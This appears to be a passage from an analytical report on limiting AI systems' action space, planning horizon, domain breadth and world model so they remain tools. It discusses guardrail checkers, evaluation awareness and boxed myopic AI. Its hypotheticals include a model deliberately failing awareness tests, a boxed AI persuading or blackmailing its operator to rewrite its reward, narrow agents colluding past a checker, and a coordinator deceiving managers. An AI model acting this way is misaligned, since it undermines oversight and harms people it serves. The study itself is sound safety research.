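Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky's tool also applies to Scientist AI, since a short "master" program could turn the predictor into an agent. A broader world model would make this agent more capable, so the safety of Scientist AI depends heavily on who controls the scaffold. An epistemic exclusion would at least still hold if the scaffold changed, until somebody connected a search tool.

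Bengio and colleagues propose one use of Scientist AI that goes beyond giving advice. It would act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking any action whose probability exceeds a threshold that people set. This may be a good way to make an agent safer, but Scientist AI is no longer a tool in this role, because it allows or blocks each action without human approval.

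### Testing for ignorance

One way to find out what a system knows is to question it. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions that test what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances. Some questions require the model to recognise text it wrote or predict its own behaviour, and others require it to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. This *situational awareness* is narrower than Carlsmith's strategic awareness, since a model can know that it is being tested without knowing anything about gaining power. But a system that behaved well only while under observation would need situational awareness.

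All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was still far below a human baseline on some of the tasks. Models trained to be chat assistants beat versions trained only to predict text, although the two kinds did about equally well on general knowledge. Chat training therefore seems to teach a model about itself, which makes it harder to build a self-unaware system by ordinary methods.

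Later models were good at telling tests from real use, which is the ability that matters most for supervision. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

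A correct answer on such a test is good evidence of knowledge if the model couldn't have guessed it from the wording, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence of ignorance. The model may have misread the question, or its developers may have trained it to deny knowing such things. The circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance* also failed their biology questions, but could answer them again after some training on Wikipedia. A model that recognises a test of situational awareness could also fail it deliberately, so the test is least reliable for the models with the most situational awareness.

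A better test is to see how quickly the model learns. An examiner can fine-tune it first on unrelated text and then on a little of the missing subject, and compare its progress with that of a model known never to have studied the subject. If it starts answering correctly much sooner, it probably already had the knowledge. But this test requires access to the model's parameters and a comparison model trained from scratch without the subject. For a large model, only the developer could afford to train one. The test also covers only the model itself, so an inspector who wants to know what a deployed product can find out has to repeat the questions with the search tool switched on.

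## Can the four limits be set independently of one another?

A company might want an AI system that can manage long and varied projects but knows very little about people. That would require loose limits on planning horizon and domain breadth and a strict limit on world-model scope. Some combinations of loose and strict limits clearly exist, since a chess engine plans far ahead in a single domain. Others may be impossible, because a system can hardly choose good actions without some way of predicting their effects.

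Researchers have disagreed about how much prediction this takes. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without a stored model of its surroundings. Others hold that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy that theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at long and varied goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

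### Goals, depth and failure rate

The proof concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states. The agent always knows the current state and never chooses at random. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability *P* of moving to each possible next state. For example, a robot that pushes a stiff door might have a 30% chance of opening it. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

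A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer a choice between several series. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by following a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 45% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, so the theorem assumes a breadth of goals as well as a long horizon.

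Depth counts sub-goals rather than time. "Eventually reach the kitchen" is a single sub-goal even if it takes all day. Depth describes what an agent can achieve, so it is closer to METR's task length than to look-ahead, but METR's hours can't be converted into sub-goals.

### How accurate the model must be

According to Theorem 1, anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate each *P* with an error of at most

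√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The agent's choices therefore contain a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Depth, *n* | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

In the first row, an observer could estimate the true figure of 50% to within 7 percentage points. The last row suggests that even an agent that does far worse than the best possible one needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But keeping the failure rate to 0.9 is hard at that depth. If shortfalls on each sub-goal compound, the agent can do only about 0.023% worse than the best possible agent on each of 10,001 sub-goals to keep a tenth of that agent's chance of success.

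The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, it allows an error of up to 0.014 at a depth of 101, even for a perfect agent. That error is larger than the probability, so if supervisors intervene only one time in a hundred, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent of this depth knows they intervene at all.

### Reading the estimates from the agent's choices

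The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Take the robot and its stiff door, and give the robot two buttons that have no effect on the door. For some number *k*, its goal is to do one of the following:

- press button A, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most *k* times
- press button B, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than *k* times

A perfect agent presses the button for whichever result is more likely. When *k* is 14, it presses B, because the door has a 55% chance of opening more than 14 times. When *k* is 15, it presses A, because the door has a 57% chance of opening at most 15 times. The observer sees the switch at 15 and divides by the 50 attempts, which gives the correct probability of 0.3. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for getting to the closed door and pushing it and one for the result. The button press adds one more, for a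 depth of 101.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may switch in the wrong place, because it can pursue the less likely result as long as that result is at least a tenth as likely as the other. The switch could then come anywhere from 11 to 19, which puts the estimate between 0.22 and 0.38. To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats the procedure for every state, action and next state.

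"At most 15 times out of 50" is a strange goal, and an enormous number of different sequences of success and failure would meet it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the stiff door, a perfect agent picks three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but picks one success over four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices are enough to show that the probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent can therefore be less general than the original proof assumed and still need a world model.

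### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as language models usually do when they pick the next token. The theorem applies to these agents only if their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which button to press can achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. The last two rows of the table above, which have a failure rate of 0.9, therefore hold only for agents that never choose at random.

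The other extension covers agents that can't fully observe their environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. It holds because the agent can move at random until it reaches the door, so the only decision that requires knowledge is which button to press at the start.

This extension assumes that goals have no deadline and that success depends on the real state of the environment rather than on what the agent observes. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if slowness carried a penalty. If goals referred only to observations, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything. Most real tasks have deadlines, and developers often train systems on what a sensor or a reviewer reports, so the extension may not apply to many real systems.

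### What a myopic agent needs to know

The formula gives no limit on the error when *n* is 1, so Richens and colleagues treated very short horizons separately. They considered a perfectly myopic agent, which must achieve every goal with its next step. According to Theorem 2, this agent's choices place no limit on any of the probabilities.

To see why, suppose all the agent's actions have the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees the agent's choices can't rule this out, so any one probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

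The agent still has to know which action works best. If one switch lights a lamp 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, it must choose the first. But it would make the same choice if the figures were 51% and 50%, so it only needs to rank the switches by reliability.

A short horizon makes a detailed world model unnecessary, but it doesn't prevent a system from having one. If a developer applies a myopic training method such as MONA to a language model, the model can keep what it learned about the world from text.

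### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 of the states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler version of the procedure in the proof. Some of the average errors were:

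| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the agents with the most training but made little difference for those with the least, presumably because the least-trained agents had little more knowledge to reveal. Every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well as long as the agent's average failure rate was low.

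However, the researchers had built all of these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model without looking inside the agent. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model would develop one, so that claim depends on the proof.

### Knowledge in pieces

Agents normally do well on some goals and fail on others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered agents that decide using only the goal and the current state. They proved that if such an agent is imperfect, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Considering deeper and deeper goals is therefore not enough to infer that an imperfect agent of this kind has an ever more accurate model.

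Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time, such as the door opening when the robot pushes it. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices are enough to estimate the transition's probability accurately. In their 20-state test, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem.

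Another experiment used a maze with 625 states. The agent planned its route with a world model built from limited experience, so the model was accurate in some places and poor in others. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the check, the agent found both by a nearly ideal route. It behaved erratically and often went in loops when the targets were a pen and paper placed at transitions that had failed the check.

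A system can be competent in one part of its environment while its model of the rest is badly wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who wants it to stay ignorant of a subject it doesn't need. But an inspector can't use the check to certify ignorance, because an agent that knows the probability may still fail by planning badly. The inspector also has to know the true probability in advance, from a simulator or records, which is possible for a maze but not for most of what a chat assistant deals with.

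### What follows for a designer

A designer can't make a system perform long and varied tasks reliably unless it has a model of whatever those tasks depend on. A robot that can complete any long series of deliveries in an office building, for example, needs an accurate model of how the doors, lifts and security guards respond to its actions. The same model could be used to plan a burglary. Richens and colleagues point out that a planner with an accurate world model can in principle find good actions for any well-defined objective in the same environment, without further experience of it. So even if the robot were trained only on deliveries, some of what it learned would be useful for other tasks.

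The theorem is a problem for proposals to leave people out of the world model, though it may not rule them out. It requires knowledge only at the level of detail used to describe the states and goals. If the deliveries depend only on where the guards are standing, the robot might manage with a model that treats them as slow-moving obstacles, as a behaviorist genie would. But if a guard's next move depends on what he believes about the robot, this crude model will predict badly, and long tasks that depend on the guard will go wrong.

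We can also use the theorem in reverse to work out how ignorance limits planning. Suppose the estimate recovered from a system's choices is wrong by 0.2 for an event with a probability of 0.5. The system then can't be perfect on all goals deeper than 13, or keep its failure rate within 0.9 on all goals deeper than 126. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data may therefore also limit how far ahead the system can plan reliably wherever that subject matters. The theorem guarantees only that the system will do badly on some deep goal, which may not be one that anybody worries about. The limit also disappears if the system can learn the missing facts while it works.

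### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns how accurately the agent models its own environment, not how much of the wider world its model covers. A chess engine that could pursue any sequence of positions on request would need an excellent model of chess but would not need to know that people exist. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment, and that different models may cover different parts. A designer can therefore combine a long planning horizon with a narrow world model by choosing a narrow environment. This is much harder for a system that has to work in an office or on the internet.

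The theorem also shows that the agent contains the information, but not how the agent uses it. A huge table listing the right action for every state and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, although looking up an entry isn't planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. The distinction matters for strategic awareness, because Carlsmith's definition requires a system to plan with what it knows about power.

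The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof relies on this because the robot has to return to a closed door 50 times. In other environments, some events are irreversible, such as a death or the permanent loss of a company's data. The theorem doesn't show what an agent must know about events that can happen only once, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

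### Adapting to new conditions requires knowledge of causes

A system may have to do the same task under new conditions. Suppose a program predicts which patients have an infection, partly from their temperature. It is then used on a ward where every patient has taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever without treating the infection. If the program has learned only that infected patients tend to have fevers, it will miss infections. To adjust without retraining, it must represent that infection causes fever and that paracetamol affects only the fever.

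Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). If a system makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough range of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which is a model of what would happen if someone intervened. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under the new conditions.

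An agent that pursues many goals in a fixed environment needs to know less about cause and effect than one whose environment changes. If a warning light and a siren always come on together, the agent can plan around them without knowing whether one sets off the other. Once somebody disconnects the light, the agent needs to know whether the light sets off the siren to predict whether the siren will still sound.

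Richens and Everitt's proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification and prediction. Many tools only predict, so the proof is relevant to them. It doesn't cover performative predictions, which influence their own outcomes, but Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it to decisions that affect the environment. The proof also requires the system to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned only some of the causes.

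A product that covers only one domain therefore still needs a richer world model if it has to work reliably in many places. Part of that model may be about people. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who worry them, the order itself is a clue to the patient's condition. A program that has to work in hospitals with different habits needs some model of how doctors decide to order the test.

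Adding tasks can also increase what a system needs to know about the world. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a description of the world good enough to rank one system's actions may not be good enough for estimating forces or pursuing a different objective. For example, a robot that only has to avoid a glass needs to know where it is, but a robot that has to pick it up also needs to know how hard it can squeeze. This argument is based on what tasks require, and it gives no figure for how much more knowledge each new task needs.

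### Where the action space fits in

A small action space does little to reduce what a system needs to know. Theorem 1 applies to any agent with at least two actions. In an environment with 20 states, cutting the actions from five to two reduces the number of probabilities to learn from 2,000 to 800, but they still involve all 20 states. Permanently keeping the agent out of part of the environment would have more effect, because the theorem doesn't require the agent to know about states it can't reach.

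Restricting a system's outputs also doesn't keep it from learning how to act. Zhu points out that text describes both what people do and what happens as a result, so training a model to predict text can teach it about both. The model has this knowledge before anyone decides whether to connect it to a screen or a command line.

Of the six possible pairs of limits, only the three that include the world model have any proof behind them:

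| Pair | How one constrains the other | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon and world model | Competence at long, varied goals requires an accurate model of what they depend on. A short horizon permits ignorance but doesn't cause it. | Proof for simplified environments, and experiments that recovered models from agents built to have them |
| Domain breadth and world model | Coping with more conditions requires knowledge of causes, and more kinds of task usually require more detail. | Proof for prediction under changed conditions, and argument for additional tasks |
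| Action space and world model | Weakly. Two actions are enough to require a detailed model, but putting states out of reach reduces what it must cover. | Proof for two or more actions, and argument about reach |
| Planning horizon and domain breadth | Neither requires the other, as the chess engine shows. But a model learned for long, varied tasks could support other tasks in the same environment. | Example and argument |
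| Action space and domain breadth | Weakly. Yes/no answers can deal with any subject, but a system needs general outputs, such as text or mouse clicks, to use most of its abilities. | Argument |
| Action space and planning horizon | Not in any obvious way. An airbag controller and a chess engine both have few outputs, but their horizons are very different. | Examples |

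## Do several limits together work where one fails?

No combination of the four limits can define a tool, because a system can stay within all four and still not be one. The airbag controller is narrow in all four ways, since it also does only one job and models only the car's deceleration, but it acts without anyone's approval.

Combining several limits may still protect the person who is supposed to decide, because one limit can hold where another fails. The protection is weaker if the limits tend to fail together.

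### A sealed room and a short episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out one combination in mathematical detail and called it *boxed myopic AI*. (Michael Cohen also led the later *Science* article on long-term planners.) The AI learns by reinforcement on a computer in a sealed room, with a human operator beside it:

1. The operator starts an episode, which has a fixed number of steps, and the door locks.
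2. At each step, the AI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the AI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
4. The AI chooses its text to earn as much reward as possible in the present episode. Later episodes count for nothing.

The room limits the action space, the episode limits the planning horizon, and each limit needs the other. Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. After three steps, the AI finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and have the computer reprogrammed to give the full reward of 1 at every step of the next 100 episodes. If the AI counted those episodes, it would expect about 1,002 from persuading him and 606 from honest work, so the room would only delay the plan until the door opened.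 If the AI counts only the present episode, which ends when he leaves, persuading him earns it 1.8 instead of 6.

Suppose the episode is just as short, but the operator has a phone and can have the computer reprogrammed by the end of the fifth step. The AI would receive 0.6 per step for five steps and 1 per step for the other five, a total of 8, so it does better by persuading him even though later episodes don't count. The design works because the AI can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then it has received all the rewards that count toward its objective.

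This design doesn't limit domain breadth, so the operator can ask for anything from a cancer treatment to a research plan. The result is a tool because the operator decides what to do with the answer. But Cohen and colleagues include the operator because only a person can score some kinds of work, not as a safety measure. For simpler tasks, they would let a program give the rewards.

### What the AI has to believe

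The room protects people only if the AI's world model reflects how the room works. The AI has to learn this model, and it could learn a wrong one that fits all its experience. For example, it might model its reward as the number in a certain memory cell instead of the number the operator types. The two numbers are identical as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an AI with the wrong model might have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

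Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI prefer world models that need little memory during an episode. Each candidate model is a program that predicts what the operator will type, and its starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes, it can use as much memory as it likes. A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and catching up afterwards. If one program needs 100 cells and another needs 120, setting β to 0.5 makes the first about a million times more likely at the start, other things being equal. The design therefore includes a third limit, on world-model scope, though this one applies only during an episode.

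They call a world model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the present episode's actions have caused. Their main safety theorem says that as β approaches 0, so does the chance that the AI fails to settle permanently on benign models. It rests on two assumptions:

- **The truth is among the candidates.** The AI must start by giving some probability to a correct model of its environment. It must also give some to a correct model of its human mentor, who chooses the AI's text during some episodes to help it learn.
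- **Harmful models need more memory.** Any sufficiently accurate world model that isn't benign must use more memory during an episode than the true one.

The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument for the setup assumes that no information leaks from the room.

The assumption about memory is plausible, because modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. The networks were generally wider for tasks with more variables, but two walking tasks with 24 variables each had networks 400 and 1,600 units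 wide, so width seems to depend on a task's difficulty as well as its number of variables. Cohen and colleagues say the comparison doesn't settle the matter and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no data for this.

### What the design costs

Nobody can run boxed myopic AI, because its first assumption requires it to simulate the entire world, alongside many other possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", but hope that developers will later be able to add its safety features to practical systems. Locking a language model in a room wouldn't be enough, because boxed myopic AI also favors world models that need little memory, and ordinary training does not.

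The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For early episodes, there is only an informal argument that the AI would first learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and much later learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A present-day language model would learn these things in the opposite order, because it learns about the outside world from its training text before anyone puts it in a room.

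Cohen and colleagues also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would. But the reward measures how convincing an answer is, so a wrong answer scores as well as a right one if the operator can't find fault with it. They suggest that once people discover a mistake, they could become better judges by asking the AI for the best argument against its next proposal. Their later paper adds a version in which two AIs debate a yes-or-no question and the operator reviews the exchange.

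They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because the AI has no aims outside the room. That is true of deception as a way to gain power, but a bridge can still collapse if the operator missed a flaw in it.

They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It could cause that harm only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves, but he would then also have to abandon the answer he came for. A company that selected among several of these AIs by their long-run results would also reintroduce a long planning horizon, as the outer loops studied by Krueger and colleagues did.

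### Narrow agents with a checker

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, but they also describe a combination of limits for people who want agents anyway. Developers would narrow an agent's knowledge, either by training it on limited data for one task or by *distilling* a general model (training another model to reproduce part of what it does). They would restrict its actions to the same field, such as driving a car or operating a robot in a drug laboratory. Scientist AI could then act as a guardrail, checking each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a short planning horizon.

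They divide agency into three parts: the ability to act, knowledge and reasoning, and the pursuit of goals. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. But each is a matter of degree, and a developer may remove less of it than intended, so they recommend restricting more than one.

Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action about once in a million dangerous actions. But if a single cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, disables all three in one case in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, and improving the individual safeguards hardly changes it. Limits on actions, limits on memory between calls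 and the checker could all fail together if they are in the scaffold. A limit on what the model has learned is less likely to fail for the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues say the checker has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get around it. To judge whether a laboratory robot's next step is dangerous, the checker may need to know about poisons, explosives and what people could do with them. So even if the agent is narrow, the system also includes a checker that isn't.

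Bengio and his colleagues caution that several narrow AIs could collude. If one agent orders chemicals and another mixes them, a checker that judges each purchase and each mixture separately could approve every step of a harmful plan. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent oracles, because it is fragile and easy to disrupt. But his argument concerns systems that answer questions, whereas Bengio's narrow agents act and can affect each other through the laboratory they share.

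### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre divides the danger differently, into autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, ranks systems by how many of these properties they have. Systems with only one are among the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). A system with two is more useful but riskier, and takes major effort to manage. Aguirre argues that developers should not build a system that has all three at a high level.

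His axes match the four dimensions only in part:

| Aguirre's property | When a system counts as strong | Nearest of the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. A system also counts if someone could easily make it do this. | Planning horizon and action space, mixed with the absence of a person's decision |
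| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. | Domain breadth |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range. | None |

A system can be extremely good at something narrow, as a chess engine is, so intelligence isn't a kind of narrowness. By including intelligence, Aguirre can tolerate systems that are broad and autonomous but not very good at anything. He doesn't give world-model scope its own axis.

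He also uses "tool" more broadly than the definition based on who decides. An auction bot places bids by itself, so it is an agent by that definition, but his "Tool AI" includes competent agents that are narrow and controllable. For systems that act by themselves, he wants a guarantee that limits what they can do, with a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure.

The essay's proposed rules depend on how many of the properties are strong. They refer to a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

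| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
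| 4 | The model also exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The rules are therefore more permissive than the rest of the essay. A developer could build a system with all three properties if the authority approved the plan. Only the computing caps lead to a ban, which would last until an international agreement lifted the caps.

The caps are also the only numerical thresholds. For the three properties, Aguirre gives only the descriptions above and some examples. Self-driving vehicles and trading bots are strong in autonomy, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality. MuZero, the game-playing program, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it would be in tier 2 and need audits. A trading bot that is strong only in autonomy would be in tier 1. Counting properties this way treats every pair of properties as equally dangerous, whatever the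 system does.

Borderline systems are harder to classify. Aguirre lists OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence. It is also a general language model, and a scaffold can let it carry out tasks with many steps, so it arguably belongs in tier 3. Yet he names no existing system as an example of full artificial general intelligence. The coding agents of 2026 would almost certainly count as intelligent, general and able to carry out tasks with many steps.

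The essay leaves more precise definitions to companies working with government agencies and non-governmental organisations. It gives more detail on the procedure for legal liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. The developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor for approval.

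To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A developer therefore can't claim that a model is harmless because it has no scaffold yet. To count as narrow, a system must have a fixed and limited set of tasks that it was specifically designed and trained to do. A program that only breaks into computers could count as narrow, even if it worked alone and outperformed every human expert. It would still need a safety case under the tier system, but its developer might avoid the stricter liability.

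### What a single score would assume

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile of four separate grades instead of counting its strong properties. The profiles show, for example, that a Waymo car has more efficacy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality. Adding the grades would assume that a step up in efficacy matters as much as a step up in generality, and nothing in the grades supports that.

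A regulator that has to approve or reject a system may still want one number. The rule for calculating it can matter more than the scores. In this invented example, 0 is the narrowest possible score and 1 is the broadest:

| System | Action | Horizon | Domain | Knowledge | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
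| Coding agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The average ranks all three systems, the minimum ties the chess engine with the oracle, and the maximum can't distinguish any of them.

If we average the scores, tightening one limit makes up for loosening another. If the oracle's knowledge score fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and its horizon score rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its average would stay at 0.55. But the oracle would now plan ahead instead of considering only its next answer, and it might still know enough about people to mislead them.

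Taking the minimum of the four scores assumes that harm requires all four kinds of breadth, so one strict limit is enough to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues reason this way about their three parts of agency, as does Aguirre when he exempts a developer from strict liability because a system is narrow. The rule is only as reliable as the strictest limit. If somebody gives the oracle a file for saving its plans and its horizon score rises from 0.1 to 0.8, its minimum triples to 0.3.

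Taking the maximum assumes that breadth of any one kind is enough to cause harm. It gives the chess engine the same score as the coding agent, which seems absurd. However, the program that only breaks into computers might score 0.9 for action and 0.1 for domain, so the maximum would rate it as dangerous, while the minimum would rate it as safe.

If we count the scores above a threshold, as Aguirre does with his properties, the result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the oracle has two high scores and the coding agent has four, but at 0.85 they have two each.

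A more sensible approach is to ask what each kind of harm requires. If a harm needs two kinds of breadth, the lower of the two scores limits it, so the minimum is the right rule for that harm alone:

| Harm | What it requires | Chess engine | Oracle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does something that nobody can undo | Action | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The system plans its way around its supervisor | Horizon and knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
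| A user learns how to do something dangerous | Domain and knowledge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The chess engine now scores low on every line, as it should. The oracle is safer than the coding agent in the first two cases and more dangerous in the third. This is still a simplification, because a system can also get around its supervisor through trial and error. The scores also aren't fully independent, since a system needs to know about whatever long and varied tasks depend on to do them well. None of these rules identifies tools, since the airbag controller would score low on all of them but isn't a tool.

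### Drexler's case for many bounded services

Narrow systems can also add up to a broad one. Drexler thinks AI should become general in this way. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task and together can do whatever people ask of them. One of these services is the development of new services. He points out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. For instance, an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone.

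He gives several reasons why people could keep directing such a collection. Developing AI is a separate job from using it, so a translation service doesn't need to be able to build or modify AI. A finished service stays the same while people test it, and they can test it thoroughly because it has a specific purpose. A large design project breaks down into smaller tasks that don't require an agent with goals of its own. Different services can also compete and check each other's work.

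Drexler has a partial answer to Gwern's argument that users will pay to remove the human step. He grants that speed matters for tactical decisions, such as when to brake, and that people may hand these over to AI. In strategic planning, quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest excellent options, and he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

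The weak point in Drexler's collection of services is whatever connects them. Some of the services coordinate others, and a coordinator may look narrow because it only passes on requests. Suppose a company uses one service to word emails to its managers, another to pay invoices of up to £1,000, and a third to predict which invoices a manager will question. If the coordinator scores higher the faster invoices are paid, it could learn by trial and error to split a £5,000 invoice into five and send them late on a Friday with a reassuring note. The collection would then be deceiving managers into approving payments, which no single service could do alone.

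Drexler acknowledges much of this. He writes that the services model reduces but does not solve the problem of controlling general AI agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study. He also warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and produce addictive applications. He expects competitive AI abilities to spread too widely for anyone to keep them in a box, which would also make a design like Cohen's hard to rely on.

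His case rests on how engineers build software, not on experiments with collections of AI services. Since 2019, developers have often built products differently, by putting a general model behind a specialised interface, as Google did with Ask Maps. If a company's email, payment and prediction services all run on the same model, they are less separate than they look, because a flaw in that model could affect all three, as well as any service meant to check them.

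### What should a limit apply to?

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also relies on composite systems, tools that combine several AIs with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor and understand. No component would come close to artificial general intelligence, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. The whole would then have two of the three properties in his scheme, so keeping it from having all three depends on limiting its autonomy. Narrow components make the system easier to inspect, but they can't ensure that a person still decides what it does.

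A regulator could therefore apply limits to at least three different things:

| What the limit applies to | Limits that suit it | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Domain breadth and world-model scope | A search tool or another model supplies what is missing |
| A product | Action space | The operator changes the scaffold or connects another product |
| Everything that runs between one human decision and the next | Planning horizon, running time and total computation | Nobody has a complete list of what is connected |

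The last of these fits the definition of a tool best. Services are separate tools if a person makes a real decision each time one passes work to another, but if nobody does, they act as a single agent, however narrow each one is.

Aguirre already proposes counting computation in roughly this way. His count for an output includes every AI that contributed to it and every AI that contributed to those AIs' inputs. It stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. If ten models produce an answer together and each runs at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, each is at a fifth of his cap of 10²⁰, but together they run at twice the cap. He doesn't define a "significant" change, so a company might argue that the count restarts when a person corrects a spelling mistake.

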